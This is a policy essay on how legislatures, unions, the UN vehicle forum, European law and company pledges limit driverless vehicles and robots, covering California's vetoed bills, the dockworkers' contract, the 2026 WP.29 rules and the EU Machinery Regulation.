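California's legislature has twice passed a bill to keep a person in the cab. The first, AB 316, would have required a human driver on board any self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg) on public roads. The requirement would have lasted at least five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sponsored the bill, and highway safety advocates supported it. Driverless technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it. Fortune (2023) reported that Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, the head of the California Labor Federation, estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state.

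Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed AB 316 in September 2023 because he thought existing law gave regulators enough authority. According to FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California*, the state already required a safety driver in autonomous trucks over 10,001 pounds, so the veto did not put driverless trucks on the road. But the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had set that requirement by regulation and could relax it without asking the legislature, which AB 316 would have prevented.

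In 2024 the legislature passed a nearly identical bill, AB 2286, which would also have required manufacturers to report collisions within ten days and called for a report on how the technology affected safety and transport jobs. Newsom vetoed it on 27 September. His *AB 2286 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) contrasted California with 35 jurisdictions, including Arizona and Nevada. According to the magazine Safety+Health, he said California "remains the only state to actively prohibit these vehicles" and pointed to new draft regulations from the DMV.

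Both houses twice passed bills the unions backed, but the governor vetoed them. California legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but they have not done so for more than four decades.

In Washington, D.C., unions had the easier task of defending an existing rule, which allows companies to test driverless vehicles only with a person behind the wheel. Charles Allen, a city council member, proposed a bill to let robotaxis (driverless taxis) carry passengers by 2028. According to Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, the bill included a $6 million charge for a three-year permit and a tax of 15 cents a mile, partly to retrain drivers. A later version added collective bargaining rights for Uber and Lyft drivers and capped the fleet at 200 vehicles per company and 800 across the city. The bill failed in committee on a 3–3 vote in November 2026.

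Allen's bill came close to passing, which is rare for a cap on the number of AI-controlled machines. Its opponents preferred the existing rule, under which no cars operate without a driver. Janeese Lewis George, the mayor-elect, said the city could not be a "guinea pig", according to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. But she and the others who voted no said they were not against driverless taxis in principle.

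The delay may lead to more deaths. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, analysed 271 million miles of its driverless travel and found 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers have over comparable distances. A company's study of its own product deserves some suspicion, but Ibrahim also cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Neither figure covers heavy trucks, which take longer to stop and do more damage in a crash, so the safety case against the California bills is less well established.

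The two outcomes fit George Tsebelis's account of veto players. In California the unions had to get a new rule past both houses of the legislature and the governor, while in Washington they needed only three of six committee members to block one.

### Congress and the highway bill

Congress could take much of this decision away from the states, as Republican leaders have tried to do with AI models. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) describes the SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390, which would preempt state laws on driverless vehicles and let manufacturers leave out steering wheels and other manual controls. In return, the bill would create federal safety standards by September 2027. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the bill would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety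 of these vehicles.

The Trump administration is less hostile to rules for driverless vehicles than to rules for AI models. In April 2025 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called the "accelerated establishment of a regulatory framework" a top priority, intended to remove unnecessary barriers to innovation, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. Jeff Farrah, who runs the industry's association, praised the bill for offering clear rules and the certainty that companies need to operate nationwide. The industry may prefer such regulation to a collection of state bans.

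Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the January draft would allow commercial use without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. He added that it required less crash reporting than NHTSA already did and let manufacturers hide the details of crashes on public roads. Unions also opposed the bill. On 10 February 2026 a House subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11. Debbie Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who had sponsored it with a Republican, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that she still expected a bipartisan law eventually. BillSponsor's tracking page, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), showed no further action by June.

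Legislation on driverless trucks advanced further, as part of a much larger bill. The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion plan for roads and public transport, would create the first federal framework for autonomous commercial vehicles that cross state lines. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the House transportation committee approved it by 62 to 2 on 22 May. That vote is weak evidence of support for driverless trucks, because the bill also contained road money for every member's district. It also included benefits for truck drivers, such as more parking and access to toilets, and the association of owner-operator truckers called it "chock-full of good things".

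The bill never reached the full House. Congress extended the existing highway law to 11 December 2026, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* predicted another extension, which would leave the subject to the new Congress in January. Campaigners want the Democrats to abandon the bill, partly because they think it would speed the arrival of untested driverless vehicles. But Rick Larsen, the Washington Democrat who is likely to chair the committee, has said he will not start from scratch, according to Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026). The change of majority may therefore matter less for driverless trucks than for AI models.

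### The dockworkers' contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, obtained a limit on automation without any new law. Its members approved a six-year contract with the port employers in February 2025, with nearly 99% in favour. Under USMX's *Master Contract*, named after the employers' alliance, port employers may not do any of the following until 30 September 2030:

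- develop a fully automated terminal or use fully automated equipment to handle containers
- use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, the large cranes that load and unload ships
- use automation, artificial intelligence or quantum computing for clerical work, such as recording which containers enter the terminal

The contract defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction". This definition alone would be a weak limit, because an employer could put one person in charge of fifty machines and claim that a human was involved. The staffing rules partly prevent this. Employers may install new rail-mounted and rubber-tyred cranes to stack containers in the yard, and workers may operate them remotely. But the operator must control the vertical and horizontal movement of the cargo, and each crane must have at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at once.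 The Journal of Commerce (2024) reported during the talks that one worker could run several of these cranes, so the staffing rule removes much of the potential labour saving.

For other new technology, an employer must notify the union before buying it and then negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If that fails, a committee with three members from each side has 30 days to settle the dispute, and after that an arbitrator decides. The union can therefore delay a semi-automated machine for seven months or more, but can't block it forever. Both sides can agree to skip the procedure for minor technology that leaves jobs and hours unchanged.

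The union can also demand an audit of any technology that has gone through the procedure, by an outside auditor whom both sides choose. An employer that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a large terminal might accept as a cost of doing business. Dockworkers also have a stronger sanction. They may stop work, despite the contract's general ban on strikes, if the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation.

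The union did not get everything it wanted. During the talks, the ILA rejected semi-automation as well as full automation and insisted that a human remain "at the helm". Fortune (2025) describes the result as a compromise that gives ports more leeway to modernise but makes them hire workers when they do. Some of the protection was already in the previous contract, quoted in Fortune (2024), which barred semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing.

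### Why a port union could do what a legislature did not

The dockworkers needed only their employers' consent to the contract. No governor could veto it, and technology companies had no vote on it.

The dockworkers could also make refusal expensive by striking. In October 2024 their three-day strike shut down container shipping on the East and Gulf coasts. President Biden could have asked a court to suspend the strike for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act, but he declined. The employers then agreed to raise wages by 62% over six years, and the union set a deadline of 15 January for a deal on automation.

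To use invented figures, suppose the employers expected automation to save them $300 million a year, or $1.8 billion over a six-year contract, and a strike to cost them $150 million a day. A strike of more than 12 days would cost them more than automation would save, so they would give up the machines if they believed the union could hold out that long. A real union also has to consider its members' lost wages. A driverless truck company that employs no Teamsters loses nothing if the Teamsters strike, and might even gain customers.

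The contract also makes it hard to avoid the union by building elsewhere. ILA members must do the covered work at any new terminal, and they may refuse to load the ships of a line that has not signed it. The Teamsters, by contrast, needed a law because a driverless truck company can enter the market without buying an existing trucking firm or hiring its drivers.

The ability to stop a port does not by itself keep automation out. West Coast dockworkers have it too, but their contract allows automation. The *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025), published by the employers' Pacific Maritime Association, quotes a clause that forbids the union to interfere with "labor-saving devices" and another that accepts robotic technology. The two unions have similar power, but the eastern one chose to use more of it to keep machines out.

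As president-elect in December 2024, Trump sided with the ILA in the dispute and wrote that the money saved by automation was nowhere near the harm it did to the workers. A government that opposes binding rules on AI developers may still accept, or even applaud, a private limit on machines that protects an organised group of voters. But the dockworkers' limit covers one industry and expires in 2030. It protects jobs and sets no conditions on the capability or safety of AI models.

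### The United Nations vehicle forum and its two agreements

Car manufacturers sell across borders, so governments have coordinated vehicle rules for decades, mainly through the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). The forum meets in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but countries outside Europe also take part. It administers two agreements that suit different legal systems.

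The 1958 agreement uses type approval, under which a public authority checks a model before anyone may sell it. Members that apply a given UN regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets approval in Germany can sell the same model in Japan without repeating the tests. The United States is not a member, because its manufacturers certify their own vehicles and no American authority issues such approvals. China and Canada are not members either.

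The 1998 agreement lets the United States, China and Canada help write common technical rules alongside several members of the older agreement, such as the European Union, Japan and Britain. Members agree on the content of a rule, then each enforces it through its own system and has no duty to recognise approvals from abroad.

| | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How a new rule passes | Four-fifths of the members voting | Consensus of the members voting |
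| What members take on | They accept approvals issued by other members that apply the rule | Those that voted yes must put the rule through their own rule-making process |
| How a member can decline | It objects within six months, or withdraws later with a year's notice | It decides against the rule at home and explains why |

A country that votes for a rule under the 1998 agreement therefore promises only to consider adopting it. The United States voted in 2008 for a global rule to make car fronts less dangerous to pedestrians, but NHTSA did not propose an American version until 2024.

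### The rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in two votes, one under each agreement. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all of them in favor. The United States, China and Canada were among 13 countries that voted to add the same rules to the 1998 agreement. That agreement works by consensus, so the Trump administration could have blocked the addition but chose to support it.

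The United Nations rules apply to systems that do all of the driving, and exclude driver assistance, in which a person must keep watching the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the version under the 1998 agreement, lists the manufacturer's main duties. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding and correcting hazards from design until the vehicle leaves service. It must test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can safely perform the whole driving task.

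For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car will stop for a child who runs out between parked vehicles. It could support the claim with thousands of simulated variations, a smaller number of track tests using a dummy, and records from public roads. The simulations count only if they are realistic, so the rules set credibility criteria for them. If the car needed five metres more to stop on the track than in the simulation, the manufacturer would have to correct the simulation before relying on it.

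Under the general standard, the system must pose "no unreasonable risk" and drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform after sale, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

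WAM expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while a UN official quoted in The Korea Herald expected January 2027. The later date fits the six months that members of the 1958 agreement have to object. A member that accepts the rules must let approved vehicles onto its market, but it keeps its own traffic laws and can still require a person on board. California's human-operator bills would have been compatible with the rules.

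China's government played a large part in developing the global rule. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China led the drafting of the core content, contributed its own test data, and is preparing more detailed mandatory national standards based on the rule. The claims come from the Chinese industry ministry, which has reason to stress China's influence. Still, they suggest that China will apply the rule, while the American vote came with no comparable plan.

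The rules leave much to the discretion of those who apply them. People can disagree about which risks are unreasonable, and an American manufacturer that certifies itself would judge its own safety case unless NHTSA decided otherwise. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

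### Why governments could agree

The product was easy to define. The version for the 1958 agreement covers listed categories of passenger, goods and light vehicles, and their one task is to steer, accelerate, brake and signal in traffic. Human drivers provide a benchmark, because every country already tests them and counts their crashes.

Manufacturers also stood to gain. *UN adopts first global standard for automated driving as China expands role* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Li Keqiang, chief scientist at a Chinese state-backed centre for connected vehicles, argued that common rules could eliminate duplicate research and testing. If a company wanted to sell a robotaxi in 40 countries and each country's approval process cost $5 million, it would pay $200 million. If one approval served all 40, the company could spend $25 million on a much more demanding process and still save $175 million.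 Such savings give a large exporter, but not a company that operates in only one country, a commercial reason to support strict rules. Mancur Olson's theory, by contrast, predicts that business will fight them.

Using an existing forum saved time. WP.29 already had members, voting procedures and a working party on automated vehicles, so governments did not have to negotiate a new treaty or set up a new institution. The United States was already a member, so the president did not need the Senate's consent.

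The UN rules cover approval for public roads, so no government had to give up a weapon either, although armies want driverless trucks. Security rivalry continued, however. A US Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bans Chinese and Russian automated-driving software from new cars, starting with the 2027 model year. The United States and China could agree on how to prove that a driverless car is safe partly because the agreement did not oblige the United States to let in Chinese ones.

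Finally, the rules helped the industry to expand. They set out how a manufacturer can get a driverless vehicle approved, but they do not limit the number of vehicles or protect jobs. A dispute over whether to replace human drivers at all blocked American legislation, and the forum did not have to resolve it. Its success is therefore better evidence that governments can agree on international licensing than that they can agree on a ban or cap.

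### What would carry over to robots

The procedural duties would carry over best to robots. A manufacturer could run a safety management system, keep a data recorder in each machine and report accidents after sale, whatever the robot was for. The size of the market is no obstacle, since governments can evidently agree on rules while a technology is still rare. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States had only about 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Korea Herald. More humanoids than that were shipped the same year.

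The safety case is harder to transfer because it has to be about a particular task. An engineer could probably write one for the four-legged robot Spot when a model can only call its short list of tools, by examining each tool and the dangerous ways of combining them. Even five tools can be used once each in 120 different orders, and there are far more sequences if the robot can repeat them. A humanoid that accepts any spoken request has no such list. There is also no "competent human" standard for general housework, since nobody issues licences for it or keeps comparable accident statistics.

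Software changes make this worse. If the owner of a robot replaces its general-purpose model with a newer one, much of the evidence in the old safety case no longer applies, even though the arms and motors are the same. Driverless cars also receive updates, but their task and the responsible manufacturer usually stay the same. One company may build a robot's body, another supply the model and a third connect them, so governments would have to decide who writes the safety case.

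Robots have no equivalent of WP.29, where governments can adopt binding rules for a whole class of machines. The International Organization for Standardization publishes safety standards for robots, but these are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Governments also have a larger military stake in robots than in driverless vehicles, as the American and Chinese restrictions on trade in robots show.

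Governments might do better to start with a narrow class of robot, such as hospital delivery carts. These carts have a defined task, a limited speed and a known setting, so a rule modelled on the one for driverless vehicles could work. But governments would be writing such rules one product at a time, and general-purpose humanoids, which worry people most, would probably come last.

Robot manufacturers also have less reason to ask for common rules. Carmakers wanted them because differences in national approval rules could keep a vehicle designed for one market out of another. Few countries require specific approval for humanoids, so common rules would eliminate little duplicate testing. That could change if large markets introduced their own demanding rules, as the European Union has begun to do for machinery that uses AI.

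## Europe: the first AI treaty and the EU's rules for machines that use AI

No international forum writes rules for robots as one does for vehicles, but European governments have made two kinds of law that can apply to robots. One is a treaty on AI and human rights, which the United States helped negotiate and signed. The other is EU product safety law, which American companies must follow if they sell robots in the EU, even if their own government opposes it.

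### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In May 2024 it adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the 46 members worked on it for two years with the EU and 11 other states. Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU among the ten signatories on 5 September 2024, the day the treaty opened for signature.

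States that join the treaty must ensure that AI systems do not violate human rights or undermine democratic institutions. They must provide for transparency and oversight, assess risks before and during use, and give people a way to complain if an AI system has violated their rights. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but each state decides for itself. A conference of the member states will review progress, but it cannot inspect companies or punish governments.

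These duties could affect a police robot that identifies demonstrators by their faces. They are much less relevant to a warehouse robot that crushes someone's hand, because the convention protects rights and democracy but sets no product safety standards.

The convention has broad exemptions. A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. The treaty does not cover national defence, so it places no limit on an army's robots. Research on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt.

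States also have considerable latitude over private companies. The full duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must address the risks but may choose how. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations about this choice. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies directly, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its own AI Act. A government that dislikes binding rules would probably adopt Ukraine's wording and do as little as the treaty's general purpose allows.

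Negotiators accepted this latitude to get more states to join. The United States, with support from Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan, wanted the treaty to cover private companies only where a state opted in, while the European Commission wanted it to cover them everywhere. The compromise requires every state to do something about private companies but doesn't prescribe any particular measure. All five countries later signed. They might have signed a stricter text too, but they had objected to one, and the exemptions removed the parts that would have burdened them most.

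The negotiators weakened the treaty until it fell within more countries' "win-sets", Robert Putnam's term for the agreements a government could get approved at home. A government's signature is therefore weak evidence of what it will do.

### One ratification

The convention was not yet in force in late October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database then listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

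According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. Once it has them, it takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. If the fifth ratification came on 15 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

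The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs but not towards the three that must come from Council members. The EU's 27 member states are unlikely to supply those three, since the EU joined on their behalf and none of them is listed separately. In practice, the three must come from the Council's other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed, so the threshold is within reach, but after more than two years none has ratified.

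The United States signed the treaty under President Biden and is still listed as a signatory. President Trump's administration has neither ratified it nor made a declaration about private companies. Signing only obliges a state not to defeat a treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States could therefore remain a signatory indefinitely without changing any American law.

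### The Paris declaration

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the United States refused to sign a non-binding statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, five months after it had signed a binding treaty. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, endorsed the statement, which called for AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy, and for more international cooperation on governing it.

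Vice-President JD Vance gave the American position in a speech to the summit. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", criticised European digital rules, and said international rules should encourage AI instead of strangling it. He also warned other governments against partnerships with authoritarian states.

The United Kingdom declined for nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and dealt too little with the harder questions of national security. The government denied that it was following the American lead. Its explanation may be sincere, but declining also helped it keep good relations with the new administration in Washington, which it wanted, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive mattered.

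If Britain and the United States meant what they said, no single change to the text would have satisfied both. Firmer language on governance might have won over Britain but made the United States even less likely to sign. Adding more on national security might have put off China.

The refusal also suggests that a government opposed to regulation won't sign an agreement just because it is voluntary. Trump's later accord with six technology companies was also voluntary, but he had set its terms, and it didn't praise any international process. Similarly, his administration could vote for the United Nations rules on driverless vehicles because they helped manufacturers sell cars. A declaration on robots would probably have to offer the United States something similar.

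### How EU law reaches a robot

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Apart from a few bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical records and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and cybersecurity.

Article 6(1) of the Act classes AI in a product as high-risk on two conditions. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in an annex, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require an independent body to assess the product.

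The relevant EU product law for most robots is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It defines a machine as a powered assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, "joined together for a specific application". An assembly that lacks only its application software still counts as a machine, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the regulation by selling a robot without its AI model.

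The regulation excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, research machines for temporary laboratory use, and many household appliances. It covers a humanoid robot built for warehouses but not a nearly identical one designed for an army.

Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements. For most machines the manufacturer does this alone and then attaches the CE mark. A few categories require a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a government has authorised. One of these covers built-in systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

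If a machine complies with the regulation, an EU country may not keep it out for reasons the regulation already covers. The country may still make rules to protect workers who use the machine, as long as those rules do not require changes to its design. The FRONTIER Act in the American Congress would draw a similar line between developers and users, but the EU set common safety requirements before it stopped its members from keeping out machines that meet them.

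### A warehouse robot with a general-purpose model

Suppose a manufacturer sells a one-armed, wheeled robot that moves boxes around a warehouse. The manufacturer adds a general-purpose AI model so that a worker can ask the robot to "clear the damaged boxes from aisle four". The model processes the camera images, plans the job, and calls the robot's own software to drive and grip. A separate laser scanner with conventional software stops the robot whenever a person comes within a metre.

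The manufacturer first has to identify the robot's safety functions. The scanner has one because it exists to prevent collisions, but the model does not, because its job is to move boxes. The robot is therefore not in a category that needs a notified body, so the manufacturer can assess it alone, and nobody outside the company has to examine the model before the robot goes on sale. The manufacturer must still define the robot's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, and remove or reduce them. It must then keep the technical file for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

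No independent assessment is compulsory, so the AI Act's second condition is not met either, and the model is not high-risk under Article 6(1). This result does not depend on the model's capability, so GPT-6 Astra and a much weaker model would be treated the same if they did the same job behind the same scanner.

Suppose the manufacturer removes the scanner to save money and instead uses the AI model to detect from the camera images whether a person is in the way. The model now performs a safety function. If its behaviour counts as "self-evolving", a notified body must examine that part of the robot, and the model is classified as high-risk.

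But the regulation does not define "self-evolving". If the model stops learning before the robot leaves the factory, the manufacturer could argue that its behaviour no longer evolves. A regulator could reply that the words "using machine learning approaches" are meant to cover behaviour that came from training. Which reading prevails matters because most models that control robots today do not keep learning after they are installed.

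The strictest design rule uses the same phrase. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour or logic and is designed for varying levels of autonomy, its control system may not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space". It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times, and the control system must be able to record its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. This rule comes closer to directly limiting physical AI integration than anything in the American bills. The warehouse robot's manufacturer could define the space as certain aisles and the task as moving boxes, then restrict the model to a short list of software calls. The manufacturer of a general-purpose humanoid might try to define the task as "general assistance", which would restrict the robot very little.

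The regulation is weaker after the sale. Suppose the warehouse replaces the model with a newer one without asking the manufacturer. A company that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, including a new assessment. A change counts as substantial only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and also requires either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A more capable planning model used with the same scanner would probably not qualify. But the robot must keep evidence of changes to its software, so an inspector could discover the replacement.

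The AI Act separately lists certain uses as high-risk, including software that monitors and evaluates workers. If the warehouse used the robot's cameras and model to score its staff, the Act's full duties would apply to the scoring, even if they did not apply to the movement of the robot's heavy arm near them.

### What the Omnibus changed

The EU amended these rules in July 2026, before most of them had started to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. Six days later, the first high-risk duties would have begun. The new dates are:

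| AI system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and monitoring workers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, directly under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |

The Commission had proposed that the duties start once technical standards were ready, and no later than the new dates for listed uses and products. Parliament and the member governments instead made those dates fixed.

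The Omnibus also moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's annex. Laws in Section A apply alongside the Act, so the maker of a high-risk product has to satisfy both. Almost none of the Act applies directly to cars, aircraft and other products covered by Section B laws. The EU writes similar requirements into those laws instead.

Only a few articles of the Act therefore still apply to high-risk AI in machinery: the test for what counts as high-risk, a new rule on testing in real conditions, and some final provisions. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* correctly describes the change as an exclusion from the Act's technical obligations, but the Omnibus also requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, along with quality management, log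 keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

The Omnibus thus kept the duties for robots but changed the route by which they apply. The new route has some risks, because the Commission has to write the requirements in delegated acts, detailed rules that Parliament or the member governments can block within two months. The amendments to the Machinery Regulation also include no fallback if the Commission misses the deadline. Until the new requirements apply, a robot's AI has to meet only the safety rules already in the Machinery Regulation. This gap could last more than 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028.

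The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to consider the latest science as well if they want to avoid liability. In the meantime, the Omnibus also lets them rely on standards written for the AI Act once those exist.

At least two duties in the AI Act appear to have no replacement, because they are not on the list that the Commission must carry over. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and a company that supplies a model for such a system must agree in writing to provide the information its customer needs. Other EU law already requires employers to consult workers about the safety of new technology, so losing the first duty may matter little. Losing the second matters more for general-purpose models, because a robot maker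 can hardly assess another company's model without that company's help. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do require developers to give basic documentation to companies that build on them.

The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component. A component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, and the recitals (the explanatory part of the law) exclude systems intended solely for automation or convenience. The warehouse robot's planning model fits that exclusion. But the definition still includes any component whose failure would endanger people, and a planning model could endanger people by sending a loaded robot down the wrong aisle. Courts may have to decide which part of the definition prevails.

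These changes also affect the EU's promise under the Council of Europe convention. The EU is the only party to have ratified the treaty. When it did so on 15 May 2026, it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that the member governments' ambassadors had confirmed the agreement to delay the Act's high-risk duties two days earlier. The delay does not contradict the declaration, which mentions that other EU law may contribute, but it postpones much of the law the EU meant to use.

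### Who wanted the changes

In the recitals, the European Union blames the delay on late technical standards and on national authorities that were not yet in place. These problems are a good reason for new dates, because a company cannot easily prove compliance when nobody has settled how to measure it, but they do not explain why machinery moved to Section B while medical devices stayed in Section A.

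In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, called for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission replied that there would be no pause. On 18 November the French and German governments backed a one-year delay for high-risk systems, and the Commission proposed its own delay the next day.

The machinery transfer seems to have been added during negotiations between Parliament and the member governments. The title of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) includes the AI Act and an aviation law, but not the Machinery Regulation. The title that Parliament adopted in June, in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), includes all three.

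DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) called the result a "major win" for manufacturers the morning after the deal. The technology trade association, whose members include American and European companies, says the transfer will save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in its first year by removing a second conformity assessment. That figure is an upper limit from a group that had campaigned for the change. A manufacturer whose AI has no safety function would save far less, because it never faced a second assessment.

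The same association complained that medical technology companies still had to follow two sets of rules, so a well-organised industry could ask for relief and not get it. Lobbying helps to explain the machinery transfer, but it was evidently not enough without support from Parliament and the member governments.

The American government pressed the EU too, including in Vance's speech in Paris. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose its code of practice for general-purpose models. Trump later threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that EU officials had discussed changes to the AI Act with his administration.

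This pressure may have made a delay more attractive, and American companies benefit from the delay. But the complaints were mainly about rules for general-purpose models and online platforms. The Omnibus kept the core duties of general-purpose model developers and gave the EU's AI Office wider powers to supervise systems built on such models. The biggest substantive change helped machine builders, a field where European firms are strong. This suggests that European industry and governments had more influence than Washington, at least on the rules for robots.

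Consumer groups and unions opposed the Commission's plan from the start. In November 2025 a coalition of 127 civil society organisations and trade unions urged the Commission not to reopen the AI Act or the EU's privacy laws. BEUC, the umbrella organisation for European consumer groups, said the plan would mainly benefit large technology companies. Both were responding to the November version, which did not yet include the machinery transfer, so their statements are weak evidence of their views on the transfer.

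Opponents of deregulation were also in a difficult bargaining position. Changing the AI Act required the agreement of the Commission, Parliament and a large majority of the member governments, which would normally make an existing law hard to change. But if the opponents had blocked the Omnibus, duties under the Act would have started in August 2026 without the standards that companies needed to meet them, and even some supporters of the Act wanted to avoid that. The opponents did get something in return, since the final law bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They can still try to influence the rules for robots while the Commission writes the new machinery requirements.

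## Limits set by companies: the robot makers' pledge and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Europe's new AI laws mostly do not apply to armies, but a company can set its own limits by refusing to sell a product for a particular use or forbidding that use in the contract.

Six robot makers promised in 2022 not to arm their machines. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon opposed these restrictions, so the dispute tested whether a company can keep a limit that its government rejects.

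### The robot makers' pledge

On 6 October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and China's Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) describes about a year of discussion before the letter.

The robot makers' main promise was that "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" (Fortune, 2022). The pledge also covered the software they develop for advanced robots, and they promised not to help anyone else arm these robots. They said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and look into technical features that could reduce the risk. They also asked policymakers to prohibit misuse, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Open letter*.

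The signatories were mainly concerned about misuse by the public. Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* mentions videos of unauthorised modifications to robots, including Boston Dynamics' Spot. They stated in the letter that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

Nobody enforces the pledge, which has no auditor, penalty or complaints procedure. A signatory can refuse to repair or update a robot that a customer has armed, but only if it knows about the weapon.

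Armed robots have appeared despite the pledge, some from companies that never signed it. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of four-legged robots, displayed one with a rifle in 2021 and did not join the pledge. A note added to Michigan Tech's page on the pledge (2022) describes a Chinese company's robot dog that carried a machine gun and could be dropped from a drone.

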